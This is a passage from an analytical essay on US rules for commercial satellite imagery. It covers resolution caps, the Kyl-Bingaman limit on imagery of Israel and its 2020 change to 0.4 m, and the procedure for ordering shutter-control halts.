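Ikonos opened the market in 1999 with images sold as 1 m resolution, though the Congressional Research Service puts its sharpest at 0.82 m. Its owner, Space Imaging, obtained a half-metre licence dated 6 December 2000. In a press release that SpaceNews carried as *Leading Provider of Visual Earth Information Poised to be the World's Only*, the company said that half-metre images would show picnic tables, large farm animals and lines of utility poles, but would not let anyone recognise a person. The company had not yet finished specifying the satellite, which it hoped to launch in 2004. A later half-metre licence, dated January 2006 and summarised in GeoEye's *Private Remote Sensing System License Summary*, set a separate cap of 2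 m for colour images.

DigitalGlobe, which merged with GeoEye in 2013, asked for a looser limit in May of that year. The Commerce Department normally had 120 days to answer such requests, but this one took about 13 months because officials consulted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and then sent the decision to the White House (Clark, 2014, *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers*). In June 2014 the company won permission to sell its existing satellites' best images immediately. It could also sell images as sharp as 0.25 m in black and white and 1 m in colour, starting six months after WorldView-3's launch that August. *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*, a news report, instead dates the six months from the start of operations, so the change may have come later than February 2015.

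The first stage improved the available imagery less than news reports suggested. They gave GeoEye-1's resolution as 0.41 m, but the federal data catalogue's entry for *GeoEye-1 Level 1B Panchromatic Satellite Imagery* shows that the satellite had collected at 0.46 m since the summer of 2013. WorldView-2, the only other satellite in the fleet sharper than half a metre, also collected at 0.46 m. Going from 0.5 m to 0.46 m gave customers 18% more pixels, but the government made them wait for WorldView-3's 0.31 m imagery, which has 2.6 times as many pixels as imagery at 0.5 m.

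The optical cap made the public's pictures worse for only about six of the 26 years between the first 1 m licences and the 2020 rule. No satellite in the fleet could take images sharper than half a metre before GeoEye-1, which began commercial work a few months after its launch in 2008. After early 2015, WorldView-3's images were coarser than its 0.25 m limit allowed. For the rest of the 26 years, the cap mostly gave advance permission for satellites that companies had not yet built.

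*Commerce Department Releases New Regulations*, the announcement of the 2020 rule, gives resolution limits as its example of the restrictions the department was abolishing. Caps survived only as temporary conditions on satellites unmatched anywhere in the world, mainly radar satellites.

### The 24-hour delay

When the government first licensed half-metre imagery, it also ordered companies to hold each picture for a day before release. *Satellite Images Capture Picture Perfect Future* (Lawlor, 2001) reported that the delay would apply to Space Imaging's next satellite. *Space* (Cole, 2001), a short item on a military news site, said the delay was meant to stop a hostile state or group from using the pictures to target American forces in near real time.

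Delaying the release of images hides movements better than capping their resolution does. A ship sailing at 15 knots can be 670 km away after a day, so yesterday's picture is of little use for hitting it, however sharp. Fixed sites such as command buildings gain little from a delay, but a cap hides their fine details. A delay can also hold up a relief team that needs a picture the same morning to find passable roads after an earthquake.

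The government had earlier been much more relaxed about delivery speed. OrbView-3, which it licensed in April 1994, offered 1 m images with real-time transmission to ground stations abroad, according to GeoEye's licence summary for the satellite. Officials apparently thought sharp images and fast delivery were each tolerable but dangerous together. President George W. Bush's 2003 imagery policy followed similar reasoning, allowing the government to reserve the "best resolution, most timely delivery" for itself and approved recipients.

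Vedda notes that the government removed the 24-hour hold sometime after that policy took effect. The hold may have delayed few pictures, since GeoEye-1 and its half-metre rivals came years after the rule.

### Whether sharpness was worth limiting

The best security argument for a cap is that it works against buyers who have no alternative. Russia had its own spy satellites and did not need GeoEye, but a smaller hostile state or an armed group had to buy its pictures. If no foreign company sold anything as sharp, a cap could deny such buyers details that would help them identify equipment or find weak points in a base's defences. The United States has more to lose than most countries if they get those details, because its forces are deployed all over the world. A cap also does fairly little harm, since the government still gets the sharpest images and many civilian buyers, such as mapmakers,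 can do their work at half a metre. Unlike an emergency order to stop selling pictures of a particular place, a standing cap does not reveal which place the Pentagon is worried about.

Martin Faga had run the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that operates American spy satellites. He told Lawlor that commercial pictures of this quality did endanger forces during operations. He also said that armies had always been observed and that imagery wasn't "some silver bullet".

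Critics can accept all of this and still object that a cap seldom hides the details that matter. One old fear is that an enemy could use the images to aim missiles at an American base's command buildings. But a building 30 m across is easy to see at 1 m resolution. The missile crew needs its position, and coarsening the image from 0.41 m to 0.5 m does not hide that. Sharper detail might help the crew tell a headquarters from a barracks, for example by its antennas, but so might watching which building the cars go to each morning.

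In a 1998 study that Thompson quotes, US Air Force lieutenant colonel Larry Grundhauser called it "simplistic" to treat spatial resolution as the deciding factor. He argued that moderately sharp colour and infrared data from several sensors might be more dangerous than sharp black-and-white pictures alone.

Critics also doubted that adversaries could use the pictures well. John Baker and Dana Johnson of the RAND Corporation thought few foreign militaries had the skill to gain a significant battlefield advantage from them, and other specialists warned that junior analysts were wrong more often than right. This argument is weaker than it looks, because sharper pictures are easier to interpret and so may help a poor analyst more than a good one. A state that lacks analysts can also hire some, and skill shortages don't last, so an assessment of foreign armies from around 2001 was a poor basis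 for permanent policy in either direction.

The risk of misreading images may even be an argument against caps. A State Department official told a symposium in 2000 that a magazine's picture of what it claimed was India's 1998 nuclear test site actually showed a livestock pen. If the magazine published soon after the test, its picture was probably coarser than 1 m, since Ikonos had not yet launched. The public will look at pictures of suspected weapons sites whatever the rules, and blurrier pictures make such mistakes more likely. Researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security, a private group that tracks nuclear proliferation, told Lawlor that 1 m images were extremely valuable to their work. Corey Hinderstein, one of its analysts, said the images changed the situation from only the United States watching to "my neighbor is watching".

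Companies also lost business because of the caps, partly because customers could turn to foreign sellers, a problem that SatNews' *Balancing Orbit* (2026) still treats as the central difficulty for regulators. The old cap also helped keep a satellite on the ground. DigitalGlobe had a second 0.31 m satellite nearly complete and planned to store it as a spare. Seven weeks after the 2014 decision, DigitalGlobe (2014) announced that it would bring the launch forward to mid-2016 and named the new limit as a significant reason.

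### Harm and benefit on the record

If the caps had been protecting something important, relaxing them in 2014–15 should have done damage. None of the accounts discussed here describes an attack or a lost secret that resulted from someone buying a picture at 0.31 m rather than at the previous limit of 0.5 m. But such an event might well stay classified, and an attacker has no reason to reveal where it got its pictures, so the lack of reports is weak evidence by itself.

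The Pentagon's behaviour is better evidence. By 2019 it had seen about four years of sales of 0.31 m imagery. Yet when it fought over the new licensing rule, its biggest concerns, according to Breaking Defense, were radar and photographs of other satellites. If it thought sharper optical images had hurt it, it would presumably have ranked them near the top of its list, unless it had given up on limiting them.

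There is also little evidence that the caps did good. In the preamble to the 2020 rule, NOAA claims that early licence restrictions "largely did protect national security", but it gives no example. The claim is true in the limited sense that the half-metre cap kept sharper pictures off the market. In a mid-1990s debate Edward McGaffigan, an adviser to Senator Jeff Bingaman, predicted that high-resolution imagery would have very few suppliers for some time. Thompson considers this a mistake, since Germany, South Korea and Taiwan had all flown or planned satellites at 2 m or better by 2006. But the prediction was closer to the truth for pictures sharper than half a metre, since DigitalGlobe's main foreign rival, Airbus, was still collecting at 0.7 m in 2014.

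So the cap denied buyers imagery they could not get elsewhere, which many export restrictions fail to do. But for most of those six years, it only kept them from getting 0.41 m imagery instead of 0.5 m, and it is hard to name a military question that could be answered at one resolution but not the other. A half-metre cap would have withheld much more detail from WorldView-3's imagery, but the government gave up that limit within months of the satellite's launch.

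### Why the limit was easy to enforce

A resolution cap is relatively easy for a regulator to enforce. GSD follows from the satellite's orbit and optics, which the company has to declare before launch, and anyone, including an inspector, can buy an image and check its pixel size. There were also few companies to watch. NOAA (2009) lists seven licensees and 16 systems, and only two of those companies, DigitalGlobe and GeoEye, operated the high-resolution optical satellites. Both relied heavily on the government as a customer and had little reason to cheat.

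Companies did most of the work of applying the caps. Todd Master, an executive at the radar company Umbra, said in Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* that a 25 cm cap on one of its products forced the company to keep separate stores of data. The images varied slightly in resolution with the viewing angle, so some were slightly sharper than the cap allowed.

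Pixel size, however, is only a rough guide to the amount of detail in a picture. Airbus took images at 0.7 m and used software to produce a 0.5 m version, so it sold about two pixels for every one its satellite had measured. GeoEye measured about three pixels for every two it sold. Both companies advertised half-metre imagery, but GeoEye's drew on nearly three times as many measurements of the same patch of ground. A regulator who compared only the advertised figures would have concluded that Airbus had caught up with its American competitor. The licensing office evidently noticed the problem, because NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021), a table of the best systems on the market, lists a South Korean satellite at 0.40 m but adds that the camera's raw figure is 0.54 m.

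### What one number missed

While regulators were deciding whether to let DigitalGlobe go below half a metre, a start-up called Skybox was promoting frequent coverage instead of sharper images. Its first satellite, launched in November 2013, took pictures at 0.9 m, much too coarse for any cap to apply. Foust's *The commercial remote sensing boom* explained that a large enough group of such satellites could photograph the same place every day or even several times a day.

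NOAA's 2021 table shows how much revisit time matters. A South Korean satellite with a resolution of 0.40 m could return to a place every 2.7 days. A Chinese group of 23 satellites, with resolutions between 0.72 m and 1.06 m, was advertised as returning every four hours, which would allow about three daylight pictures a day. The South Korean picture would be better for identifying the exact type of an aircraft, but the Chinese pictures would be better for finding out when the squadron leaves. A resolution cap of half a metre would not restrict the Chinese pictures, because they are already less sharp than that.

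The government did eventually regulate imaging frequency. Some of its temporary conditions under the 2020 rule restricted "rapid revisit", and it lifted several of these in July 2023 along with most of the radar limits. It also limited delivery speed with a 24-hour hold, which it later dropped.

Resolution caps gave regulators less control over how images were analyzed. At a resolution of 0.9 m, a 15 m by 10 m box around a fighter aircraft still covers about 185 pixels. A program that compares today's picture of an airfield with yesterday's can flag a new shape of that size without identifying it, and can check hundreds of airfields while a human analyst studies one. Sharper images make these programs more accurate, and DigitalGlobe advertised them for that purpose in 2014, but the programs can also work with images at resolutions that no American cap on general sales had restricted since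 the 1990s. The 2020 rule assigns satellites to tiers by their "unenhanced data", the imagery before such analysis, so a customer's software doesn't affect a satellite's tier.

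## The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment: a cap tied to what foreigners sell

The caps on general sales applied to imagery of the whole world. A separate law limits satellite imagery of Israel, without setting a numerical resolution limit. It is section 1064 of the defence authorisation act for 1997, named the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment after two of its Senate sponsors. Under the text in US Congress' *Conference Report on H.R. 3230*, an agency may license a company to collect or distribute such imagery only if the imagery is "no more detailed or precise than satellite imagery of Israel" already "available from commercial sources". A second paragraph of the section puts the same condition on the release of the government's own spy-satellite photographs.

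If the sharpest picture of Israel on the market has a GSD of 2 m, American companies may sell 2 m pictures. If a rival starts selling at 0.5 m, the limit should move to 0.5 m. Read literally, "commercial sources" would include American companies, so one firm's illegal sale could make sales at that resolution legal for everyone else. NOAA avoids this by counting only foreign sellers, an interpretation it sets out in *About the Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*. American companies can therefore sell pictures as sharp as the foreign product, but no sharper. The tiers in the 2020 licensing rule rest on a similar test.

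The design is sensible in principle, because the restriction should loosen as foreign sales make it ineffective. But someone has to check what foreigners sell, and the law did not specify who should do this or how often.

### Riyadh, Dimona and the vote of 1996

Israel had worried about American imaging companies for several years. The State Department rejected the United Arab Emirates' attempt to buy a satellite in 1992, reportedly in part because of Israeli pressure, according to *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, a 2018 study by the Oxford archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley. In 1994 an American company called Eyeglass, later GeoEye, announced plans for a ground station in Riyadh that would have given Saudi Arabia sharp pictures of the whole Middle East. After months of Israeli lobbying, Senator Jeff Bingaman and Jon Kyl, then in the House, led members of Congress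 in writing to the Commerce Secretary. Eyeglass promised in May 1995 that its satellites would not cover Israel.

President Clinton had ordered the release of more than 860,000 spy-satellite photographs taken between 1960 and 1972. On 25 June 1996, Israel's most-read newspaper, Yediot Aharonot, printed one of them on its front page, a 1971 picture of the country's nuclear reactor at Dimona. Kyl, by now a senator, introduced the amendment the next day and presented it as a response to the declassification, which he said could unintentionally harm Israel's security. The Senate passed it by voice vote, according to Aviation Week's *Senate provision stops sale of high resolution imagery of Israel*.

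Kyl's stated reason explains the amendment's paragraph on old spy photographs better than its paragraph on private companies, which had nothing to do with Clinton's order. The Riyadh affair is a more likely motive for the paragraph on companies. Kyl (1998), in *Commercial Space Act of 1998*, raised imagery of Israel again when Congress was about to narrow companies' duty to report agreements with foreign nations.

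Israeli officials had reportedly asked the Clinton administration for a resolution limit of 3 m. The amendment gave them less protection because Russia was already selling 2 m imagery, which shows any object with 2.25 times as many pixels as 3 m imagery.

Representative Walker, who supported the defence bill as a whole, complained that the Senate had adopted the provision without hearings or debate. He had helped to soften it in negotiations between the two chambers but still thought it was a mistake. The government had already issued nine licences for imagery as sharp as 1 m, after weighing American and allied security, and none of them limited imagery of Israel. Aircraft in international airspace could photograph the country in more detail than the satellites could. Companies owned by the Israeli government also planned to sell satellite imagery, so the amendment might protect an Israeli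 business at American expense.

Walker's main objection was that the amendment would hand American firms' lead to foreign ones, and with it control over who photographs Israel. He argued that none of the countries that took over would care as much about Israeli security as the United States did. He was right that foreign companies would move in, though it took about 16 years for a European company to put sharp pictures of all of Israel on the market. His objection is also a little weaker if American companies were so far ahead in 1996, because a limit on them would then keep sharp pictures from most buyers for a while.

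### What counts as Israel

Section 1064 mentions only Israel, but regulators and companies have also applied it to the West Bank, Gaza and the Golan Heights. Zerbini and Fradley say the Palestinian territories were included because no American government had recognised a Palestinian state. This is odd, because not recognising a Palestinian state is different from treating the West Bank as part of Israel, and a literal reading of the section would leave these territories out.

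Fradley (2020) writes in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* that the restrictions at times also covered border areas of Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon. Satellite pictures come in large rectangles that don't follow borders, and companies have little reason to restrict only the part that shows Israel. Joe Morrison, an executive at the radar company Umbra, told Payload in 2023 (*Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*) that Umbra treated a whole picture of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt as restricted if a corner of it included Israel. He said there was "absolutely no upside to testing the limits of this thing".

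### How a moving limit stopped at 2 m

In November 1996 NOAA decided that a resolution of 1 m would be acceptable. Officials judged Russia's 2 m film pictures equal in quality to 1 m digital ones. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments found no 1 m imagery that was "readily and reliably available" and set the limit at 2 m instead.

Photonics Media's *US Halts Satellite Images of Israel* (1998) reported that 2 m pictures could still reveal a tank, while 1 m pictures would show objects as small as a rifle box. The second claim is doubtful, because a box about a metre long covers at most one pixel. But the decision did leave American companies with only a quarter of the pixels NOAA had been willing to allow two years earlier.

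The foreign benchmark may already have been wrong when the departments set it. Carnegie Endowment (1999) described an American-Russian venture selling 2 m pictures over the internet. Issues in Science and Technology's *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, from the late 1990s, put the resolution of the Russian firm Sovinformsputnik's imagery at 1.5 m. If the 1.5 m pictures included Israel and ordinary buyers could get them, the law allowed American companies to sell images with nearly 80% more pixels for the same area than the regulators permitted.

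It is unclear how the limit came to cover satellites licensed before 1996. Walker had said the amendment would affect only future licences. Yet Ikonos was licensed in 1994, and a State Department memo of June 2000, quoted by Zerbini and Fradley, describes it as selling 0.82 m pictures of the whole world except Israel. Officials also used the 2 m figure to keep old spy photographs secret. The memo concerned photographs from the KH-7 satellites of the 1960s, whose sharpest pictures had a resolution of 0.6 m. At least a hundred KH-7 photographs covering Israel were still classified when Zerbini and Fradley wrote.

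NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006) set out a procedure for moving the limit. At least once a year, the Commerce Department would check what resolution was "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities" from foreign sources and publish the result in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Zerbini and Fradley found no published findings, only a brief mention of a 2007 review that led to no change.

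The 2006 wording also made the test harder to pass. Someone has to sell sharper pictures of Israel from a foreign satellite to ordinary customers, dependably and in quantity; a satellite that can take such pictures is not enough. In 2011 newspapers predicted that Turkey's Göktürk-2 satellite would end the restriction, but Zerbini and Fradley point out that it was a military satellite whose pictures would never reach the market.

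In its 2018 and 2020 reviews, NOAA did not count images from countries whose governments restrict the resolution that companies may sell, even when those images were on sale, according to *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), a briefing by a NOAA analyst. Presumably NOAA excluded them because a government with such a rule could withdraw the images. The exclusion also means that Israel could keep the American limit in place by persuading other countries to adopt limits.

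### What two archaeologists found

Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley worked on a project that uses satellite images to record endangered archaeological sites in the Middle East and North Africa. Their images had a resolution of about 0.5 m in Jordan and most other countries, but only 2 m in the Palestinian territories, which was enough to show new buildings and farmland but not looters' pits. In early 2017 they spent two weeks checking whether the limit still matched what foreign companies sold.

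They identified the foreign satellites that could take pictures at a resolution of 1 m or better, and mapped how much of Israel and the Palestinian territories each operator's archive covered. The table gives the black-and-white figures for the suppliers they mapped. Each of these operators used software to produce a finer pixel than the satellite had measured.

| Satellites | Operator's base | Launched | GSD measured | GSD sold | Archive coverage |
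|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades (two) | Europe | December 2011, December 2012 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All of Israel and the Palestinian territories |
| Kompsat-3 | South Korea | 2012 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All of both |
| Deimos-2 | Spain | June 2014 | 1 m | 0.75 m | 26% of Israel, 44% of the West Bank |
| Kompsat-3A | South Korea | March 2015 | 0.55 m | 0.4 m | 6% of Israel, 16% of the Palestinian territories |
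| TripleSat (three) | Britain and China | July 2015 | 1 m | 0.8 m | Nearly all of both |

They also tried to buy pictures from American retailers. One first refused to sell them Pléiades pictures of the Palestinian territories, then agreed after further checks that it did not explain. Another insisted that it could not sell Pléiades pictures sharper than 2 m, but offered Kompsat-3A pictures of the same area that were sharper than the ones it had refused to sell. American retailers do not need a NOAA licence to resell foreign pictures, so the amendment did not restrict either retailer, but both seem to have followed it because they thought it did.

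Google Earth already offered some sharp pictures for free. In its Pléiades images, Google had blurred most of the Israeli territory but left a strip about 1.5 km wide along the Lebanese border. It also left about 175 square kilometres of the West Bank unblurred. At one site there, an American picture from August 2013 showed an indistinct hillside, and a European one from that November showed round holes that were probably looters' pits. Zerbini and Fradley suggest that Google was quietly protesting the restriction. A careless edit is at least as plausible for the strip in Israel, but it would not explain why Google left the West Bank area sharp while blurring Israel next door.

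The study concluded that foreigners had sold 0.5 m pictures of the whole area since 2012, and that NOAA should have moved the limit then. The evidence for Pléiades is strong, because the satellites had covered all of Israel and UN analysts had used their pictures to assess damage in Gaza in 2014. The case for lowering the limit to 0.4 m was weaker in 2017, because Kompsat-3A's archive covered only a small part of Israel.

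### From rejection to reversal

Fradley and Zerbini emailed NOAA in March 2017 and got no reply. By August, the minutes of NOAA's advisory committee on commercial imaging showed that a review was under way. Industry probably did more than the archaeologists to prompt it. Atkins's *Israel could soon be 'unblurred' on Google Earth* reported from the committee's records that two American companies had submitted evidence of sharper foreign images.

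The review took more than a year. In October 2018 NOAA announced, without explaining its methods, that imagery sharper than 2 m was not readily available from foreign sources. Fradley wrote that the news left the two men "deflated" because they thought their published evidence was conclusive.

NOAA had a possible defence that Pléiades pictures were not "readily and consistently available". One of the two retailers that the archaeologists approached had refused to sell them the pictures, and the other had hesitated. But the retailers were reluctant largely because they believed that American rules forbade the sale. The limit discouraged people from selling foreign pictures, and the difficulty of buying them then counted as a reason to keep the limit.

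The archaeologists next turned to Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network with members in Washington. Zena Agha wrote about the issue, and Mimi Kirk attended the advisory committee's meetings and pressed it on the review's failings. Fradley says this annoyed the committee. In June 2019 the committee acknowledged there would be another review in 2020. Zerbini died of cancer that July.

Sarah Brothers ran the new review at NOAA. She counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries that operated satellites with a resolution finer than 2 m and sold the images, and she contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five of the 16 sold images of Israel that sharp, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. NOAA then received 12 sample images and had each one independently analyzed twice. The finest had a GSD of 0.4 m, and the measured resolution was on average within 6 cm of what was advertised. NOAA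 did not buy any images. Its licensing director, Tahara Dawkins, told the advisory committee that the samples were free, according to SpaceNews.

Brothers announced the result on 25 June 2020, and the Department of Commerce made it official in July (US Department of Commerce 2020). The limit went from 2 m to 0.4 m, for archived pictures as well as new ones. Asked what had changed since 2018, Brothers said that resellers now offered foreign pictures that had been very hard to get in the United States a few years earlier. This may be partly true, but Pléiades had covered all of Israel well before 2018, and American retailers were offering sharp pictures of it in 2017. Five sellers out of 16 is also a minority. NOAA probably changed its mind as much because it looked more seriously as because the market had changed.

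### Twenty-five times the pixels, eight years late

For the same piece of ground, American companies could now sell 25 times as many pixels:

(2.0 ÷ 0.4)² = 25

After the change, a car covered about 62 pixels instead of 2.5. The box around a fighter aircraft went from 38 pixels to about 940, enough for an analyst to make a fair guess at the type of aircraft rather than just count them. WorldView-3 captures 10.4 million pixels per square kilometre, but over Israel its operator could sell only 250,000 before the change and 6.25 million after it.

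Between 2012 and 2020, American companies sold pictures of Israel with a sixteenth as many pixels as Airbus's. Allowing for Airbus's software, the true gap was closer to eight times. The delay of about eight years runs from the first Pléiades sales to the notice of July 2020. With yearly reviews, the limit would have moved in 2012 or 2013. The real delay may have been longer, because other foreign satellites had been flown or planned by 2006, but nobody seems to have established whether their operators sold pictures of Israel.

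The new limit has a flaw in the other direction. If the 0.4 m sample came from Kompsat-3A, the sharpest foreign source Zerbini and Fradley found, the satellite measured the ground at only 0.55 m. An American satellite that actually measures at 0.4 m collects almost twice as much information about the same area. On a strict reading of "no more detailed or precise", its images might be illegal. By comparing advertised pixel sizes, the Commerce Department gave American companies a small lead that the amendment was supposed to deny them.

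The delay was long partly because few people with influence had much to gain from ending it. Israel and the Palestinian territories make up about 0.02% of the Earth's land, so lost sales there mattered little to a company that sold images of the whole world. Zerbini and Fradley thought that American operators, who depended on the government for their licences, had little to gain by raising such a politically awkward issue. Researchers lost the most, but they had no standing in the licensing system.

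### What each side stood to lose

Amnon Harari, who ran space programmes at Israel's Defence Ministry, said after the announcement that he did not think the Americans had consulted Israel first. "It's always preferable to be seen blurred, rather than precisely", he told Israeli radio, as quoted in Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel*. Israel feared that armed groups would use commercial pictures to plan rocket strikes on bases, power stations and other important sites.

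The fear is reasonable, although a 2 m picture is enough to locate a power station, and a sharper one mainly helps in choosing which part of it to hit. Iran, which backs Hezbollah, has imaging satellites, and from 2012 anyone with money could have ordered Pléiades pictures from Airbus. But an order creates a record, and the seller can turn down a suspicious customer, while Google Earth is free and doesn't screen its viewers. For eight years the American limit probably did more to keep the sharpest pictures off free maps than to hide Israel from its enemies, which gives some protection against a small group but very little against a state.

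But the limit hindered research and monitoring. Archaeologists could not see looting or survey places that are hard to visit, such as a large army firing zone in the Judean Desert. Zerbini and Fradley say the amendment was most likely why Human Rights Watch could not use sharp images of Gaza in its reports. Hagit Ofran of Peace Now, an Israeli group that monitors settlements, said the old pictures made it difficult to tell a new house from a chicken coop. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, told Atkins that investigators could use the shape of impact craters to work out where rockets had come from, which would expose Hamas as well as Israel.

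It is fair to say that the amendment had a real security benefit in 1998, and that most of it had gone by the time the Commerce Department looked into it properly. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* called Israel's security a "pretext" for the amendment, but this goes too far, because Israeli officials were plainly worried about the Saudi ground station and the Dimona photograph.

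### The limit since October 2023

NOAA had just lifted most of its remaining temporary restrictions on American companies when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The limit on images of Israel remained because only Congress can repeal it. Payload contrasted the few early pictures of the war with the many images of Russian tanks before the invasion of Ukraine.

The 0.4 m limit does not explain much of that difference, since images at that resolution show a tank clearly. Matt Korda, who studies nuclear programmes at the Federation of American Scientists, told NPR that there was no longer a huge difference between what he could see of Israel and of the United States (*The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country*). Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite data at the Middlebury Institute, found high-resolution pictures of Gaza practically as available as before the war. The one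 change he noticed was that the American company Planet had stopped putting its sharpest new pictures of Gaza straight into its general catalogue and instead gave them to journalists through a separate folder. Planet said it had added a review to reduce misuse. The amendment did not require this, since it limits only how detailed a picture is, not how soon or to whom a company sells it.

In Israel the complaint was the opposite. In 2025 Yedioth Ahronoth, the newspaper that had printed the Dimona photograph in 1996, reported that 0.4 m pictures of the reactor, secret bases and army units in Gaza were on Google's and Apple's maps, according to TRT World's *Satellite images expose Israel's nuke sites, Gaza raids*. The newspaper thought the Israeli government could do little about American companies as long as they obeyed the amendment. The pictures of Dimona are the more serious problem, because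 army units move and pictures on public maps are often months old.

As of late 2026, the amendment is still in force and the limit still appears to be 0.4 m. The Commerce Department said in 2020 that it would routinely review the limit and publish any new finding in the Federal Register, but no later finding seems to have appeared there. Meanwhile, the American government has pressed companies to withhold sharp pictures of the region altogether, according to a New York Times report relayed by Abdel-Ghani (2026) in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*.

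For radar, the limit may again be stricter than what foreign companies sell. It applies to every kind of instrument, but the 2020 review focused on optical images. Foreign radar images at 0.24 m, which had helped prompt the new licensing rule two months earlier, already had nearly three times as much detail as the 0.4 m limit allows. Umbra has since released a 0.16 m radar image, published in Defense Daily, of a pineapple-garden maze in Honolulu. An image of Tel Aviv at the 0.4 m limit would have less than a sixth as much detail. If foreign companies readily sell 0.24 m radar images of Israel, American companies are entitled to match them. Morrison told Payload that the industry could ask NOAA to change the standard if a foreign company published sharper images of Israel, and under the 2020 notice anyone can submit evidence.

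## Shutter control: the power to order a halt

Shutter control is the power to halt a company's photography or sales in a particular area. It is meant for emergencies, unlike resolution caps and the limit on imagery of Israel, which apply every day.

### How the wording changed

Clinton's 1994 directive allowed the Commerce Secretary to limit what a licensed company collected or distributed when national security, international obligations or foreign policy might be compromised. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State decided whether this condition was met, and the Commerce Secretary imposed any limit after consulting them.

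In February 2000 the departments agreed on a detailed procedure, which NOAA summarised in an appendix to its 2006 regulations. It moved the main decision from Commerce to the Secretary of Defense or State, who would set the terms of a halt for Commerce to pass on to the company. A halt should cover the smallest area and last for the shortest time necessary. Officials also had to consider milder measures, such as delaying the pictures or narrowing the satellite's field of view.

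The 2006 regulations put the power to order a halt into every licence. During a halt, the company would have been barred from selling the withheld pictures to anyone but the American government. It would have had to sell them to the government on request, but the government had no obligation to buy any.

One commenter asked NOAA to define "adversary" so that the regulations would set some standard for when a halt was allowed. NOAA refused, saying that national security strategy documents dealt with that question. Companies did not know what would lead the government to order a halt, although they knew how it would do so.

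The 2020 rule renamed the order a limited-operations directive and relied on the departments' 2017 memorandum for the procedure.

| Version | When it applies | Who sets the terms | Limit on area and time | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 directive | Security, international obligations or foreign policy may be compromised | Commerce, after consulting Defense or State | Whatever the situation requires | All licensees |
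| 2000 procedure and 2006 regulations | "Significant" security or foreign policy concerns, or international obligations | Defense or State | Smallest area, shortest period | All licensees |
| 2020 rule and 2017 memorandum | "Increased" security concerns, international obligations or foreign policy interests | Defense or State | Smallest area, shortest period | Tiers 2 and 3 only |

The current text no longer includes the word "significant", which on paper makes a halt easier to justify. In the eCFR version, the licence condition covers periods of increased security concern "and" cases where international obligations or foreign policy require a halt, while the memorandum uses "or". The regulation prevails where the two conflict, so a company could argue that both grounds must be present. A court would probably reject that argument, since the Secretary of Defense is responsible for one ground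 and the Secretary of State for the other.

None of the versions limits how long a halt can last. Unlike a temporary condition on a Tier 3 satellite, a directive has no expiry date, so nobody has to renew it. The only protections against a long halt are the word "temporarily" in the licence and the instruction to keep the period short.

The largest change in 2020 was to exempt Tier 1 satellites, which have foreign competitors, from shutter control. Tier 1 companies still have a general duty to preserve national security, but this doesn't give the government another way to order a halt, because the duty covers only what the licence's other conditions spell out, and no Tier 1 condition mentions directives.

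The exemption could end a halt early if a foreign firm started selling equivalent pictures and Commerce moved the American satellite to Tier 1. But Commerce chooses when to recognize the foreign pictures as equivalent, and would have little reason to hurry in a crisis.

### An order from start to finish

Suppose the Pentagon is moving ships into a foreign harbour and wants no new radar pictures of the harbour sold for a week. The only satellites that can take them belong to an American company in Tier 2.

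Commerce already has a contact at the company and has given Defense, State and the intelligence agencies any documents describing how the company would comply. Officials from these departments first try to agree on terms. They have to leave enough time for the Commerce Secretary to speak personally to the Secretary of Defense if they can't agree.

The Secretary of Defense consults the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then issues a determination that describes the security interest at risk and sets the conditions. Only the Secretary or an acting Secretary can issue it. In an urgent case, the Secretary can skip consulting Commerce.

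Under the 2017 memorandum, officials must consider letting the company sell its pictures late, sell coarser ones or obscure part of the scene instead of banning photography, provided it has the means. A delay of several days might protect the ships nearly as well as a ban, and the company would still have pictures to sell.

Commerce must notify the company immediately. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Compliance and Monitoring* page, the licensing office sends the directive by phone, email or both. The company immediately acknowledges that it has received and carried out the directive, and must report any failure to comply as soon as possible. It may also have to encrypt the data the directive covers, using keys of at least 256 bits. Inspectors normally give 48 hours' notice but can demand immediate access. The halt ends when the "appropriate authority" tells the licensing office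 to lift it and the office notifies the company.

A Commerce Secretary who thinks the order is a mistake must still send it, but can complain to the White House at the same time. The national security adviser may then bring the departments together and, if they cannot agree, refer the matter to the president. They should make every effort to settle it within seven working days, which is at least nine calendar days, so a week-long halt could end first. The 2000 procedure required the adviser to start these talks, but the 2017 version only allows it.

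When departments disagree over a new licence, Commerce withholds the licence while they argue. A halt takes effect before any argument, which makes sense when ships are at sea, but it means that Commerce, the department responsible for the industry, cannot delay one.

The eCFR text does not list directives among the decisions a company can appeal, and the bar on challenging military or diplomatic judgements would probably rule out an appeal anyway. Under the 2006 regulations, a company likewise could not get a hearing on limits of this kind, but the refusal counted as "final agency action", which a company normally needs before it can sue. A company that thought a halt unlawful could therefore probably sue, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

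Fines would be a weak deterrent for a large company. Under the 2006 regulations, the maximum was $10,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. GeoEye's expected revenue for 2009 was roughly $750,000 a day, so the maximum fine would have been just over 1% of its daily revenue. The greater risks of disobeying an order were that NOAA could seize the pictures and ask a federal court to suspend the licence, and that the company would antagonise its largest customer.

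### The First Amendment objection

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids publication in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow one, because the First Amendment protects freedom of the press. News organisations took an interest in satellite licensing before any American company sold sharp pictures from orbit. In 1988 the Radio-Television News Directors Association asked the government to reopen its first licensing regulations, and the government agreed in January 1989, according to a proposed rule from NOAA.

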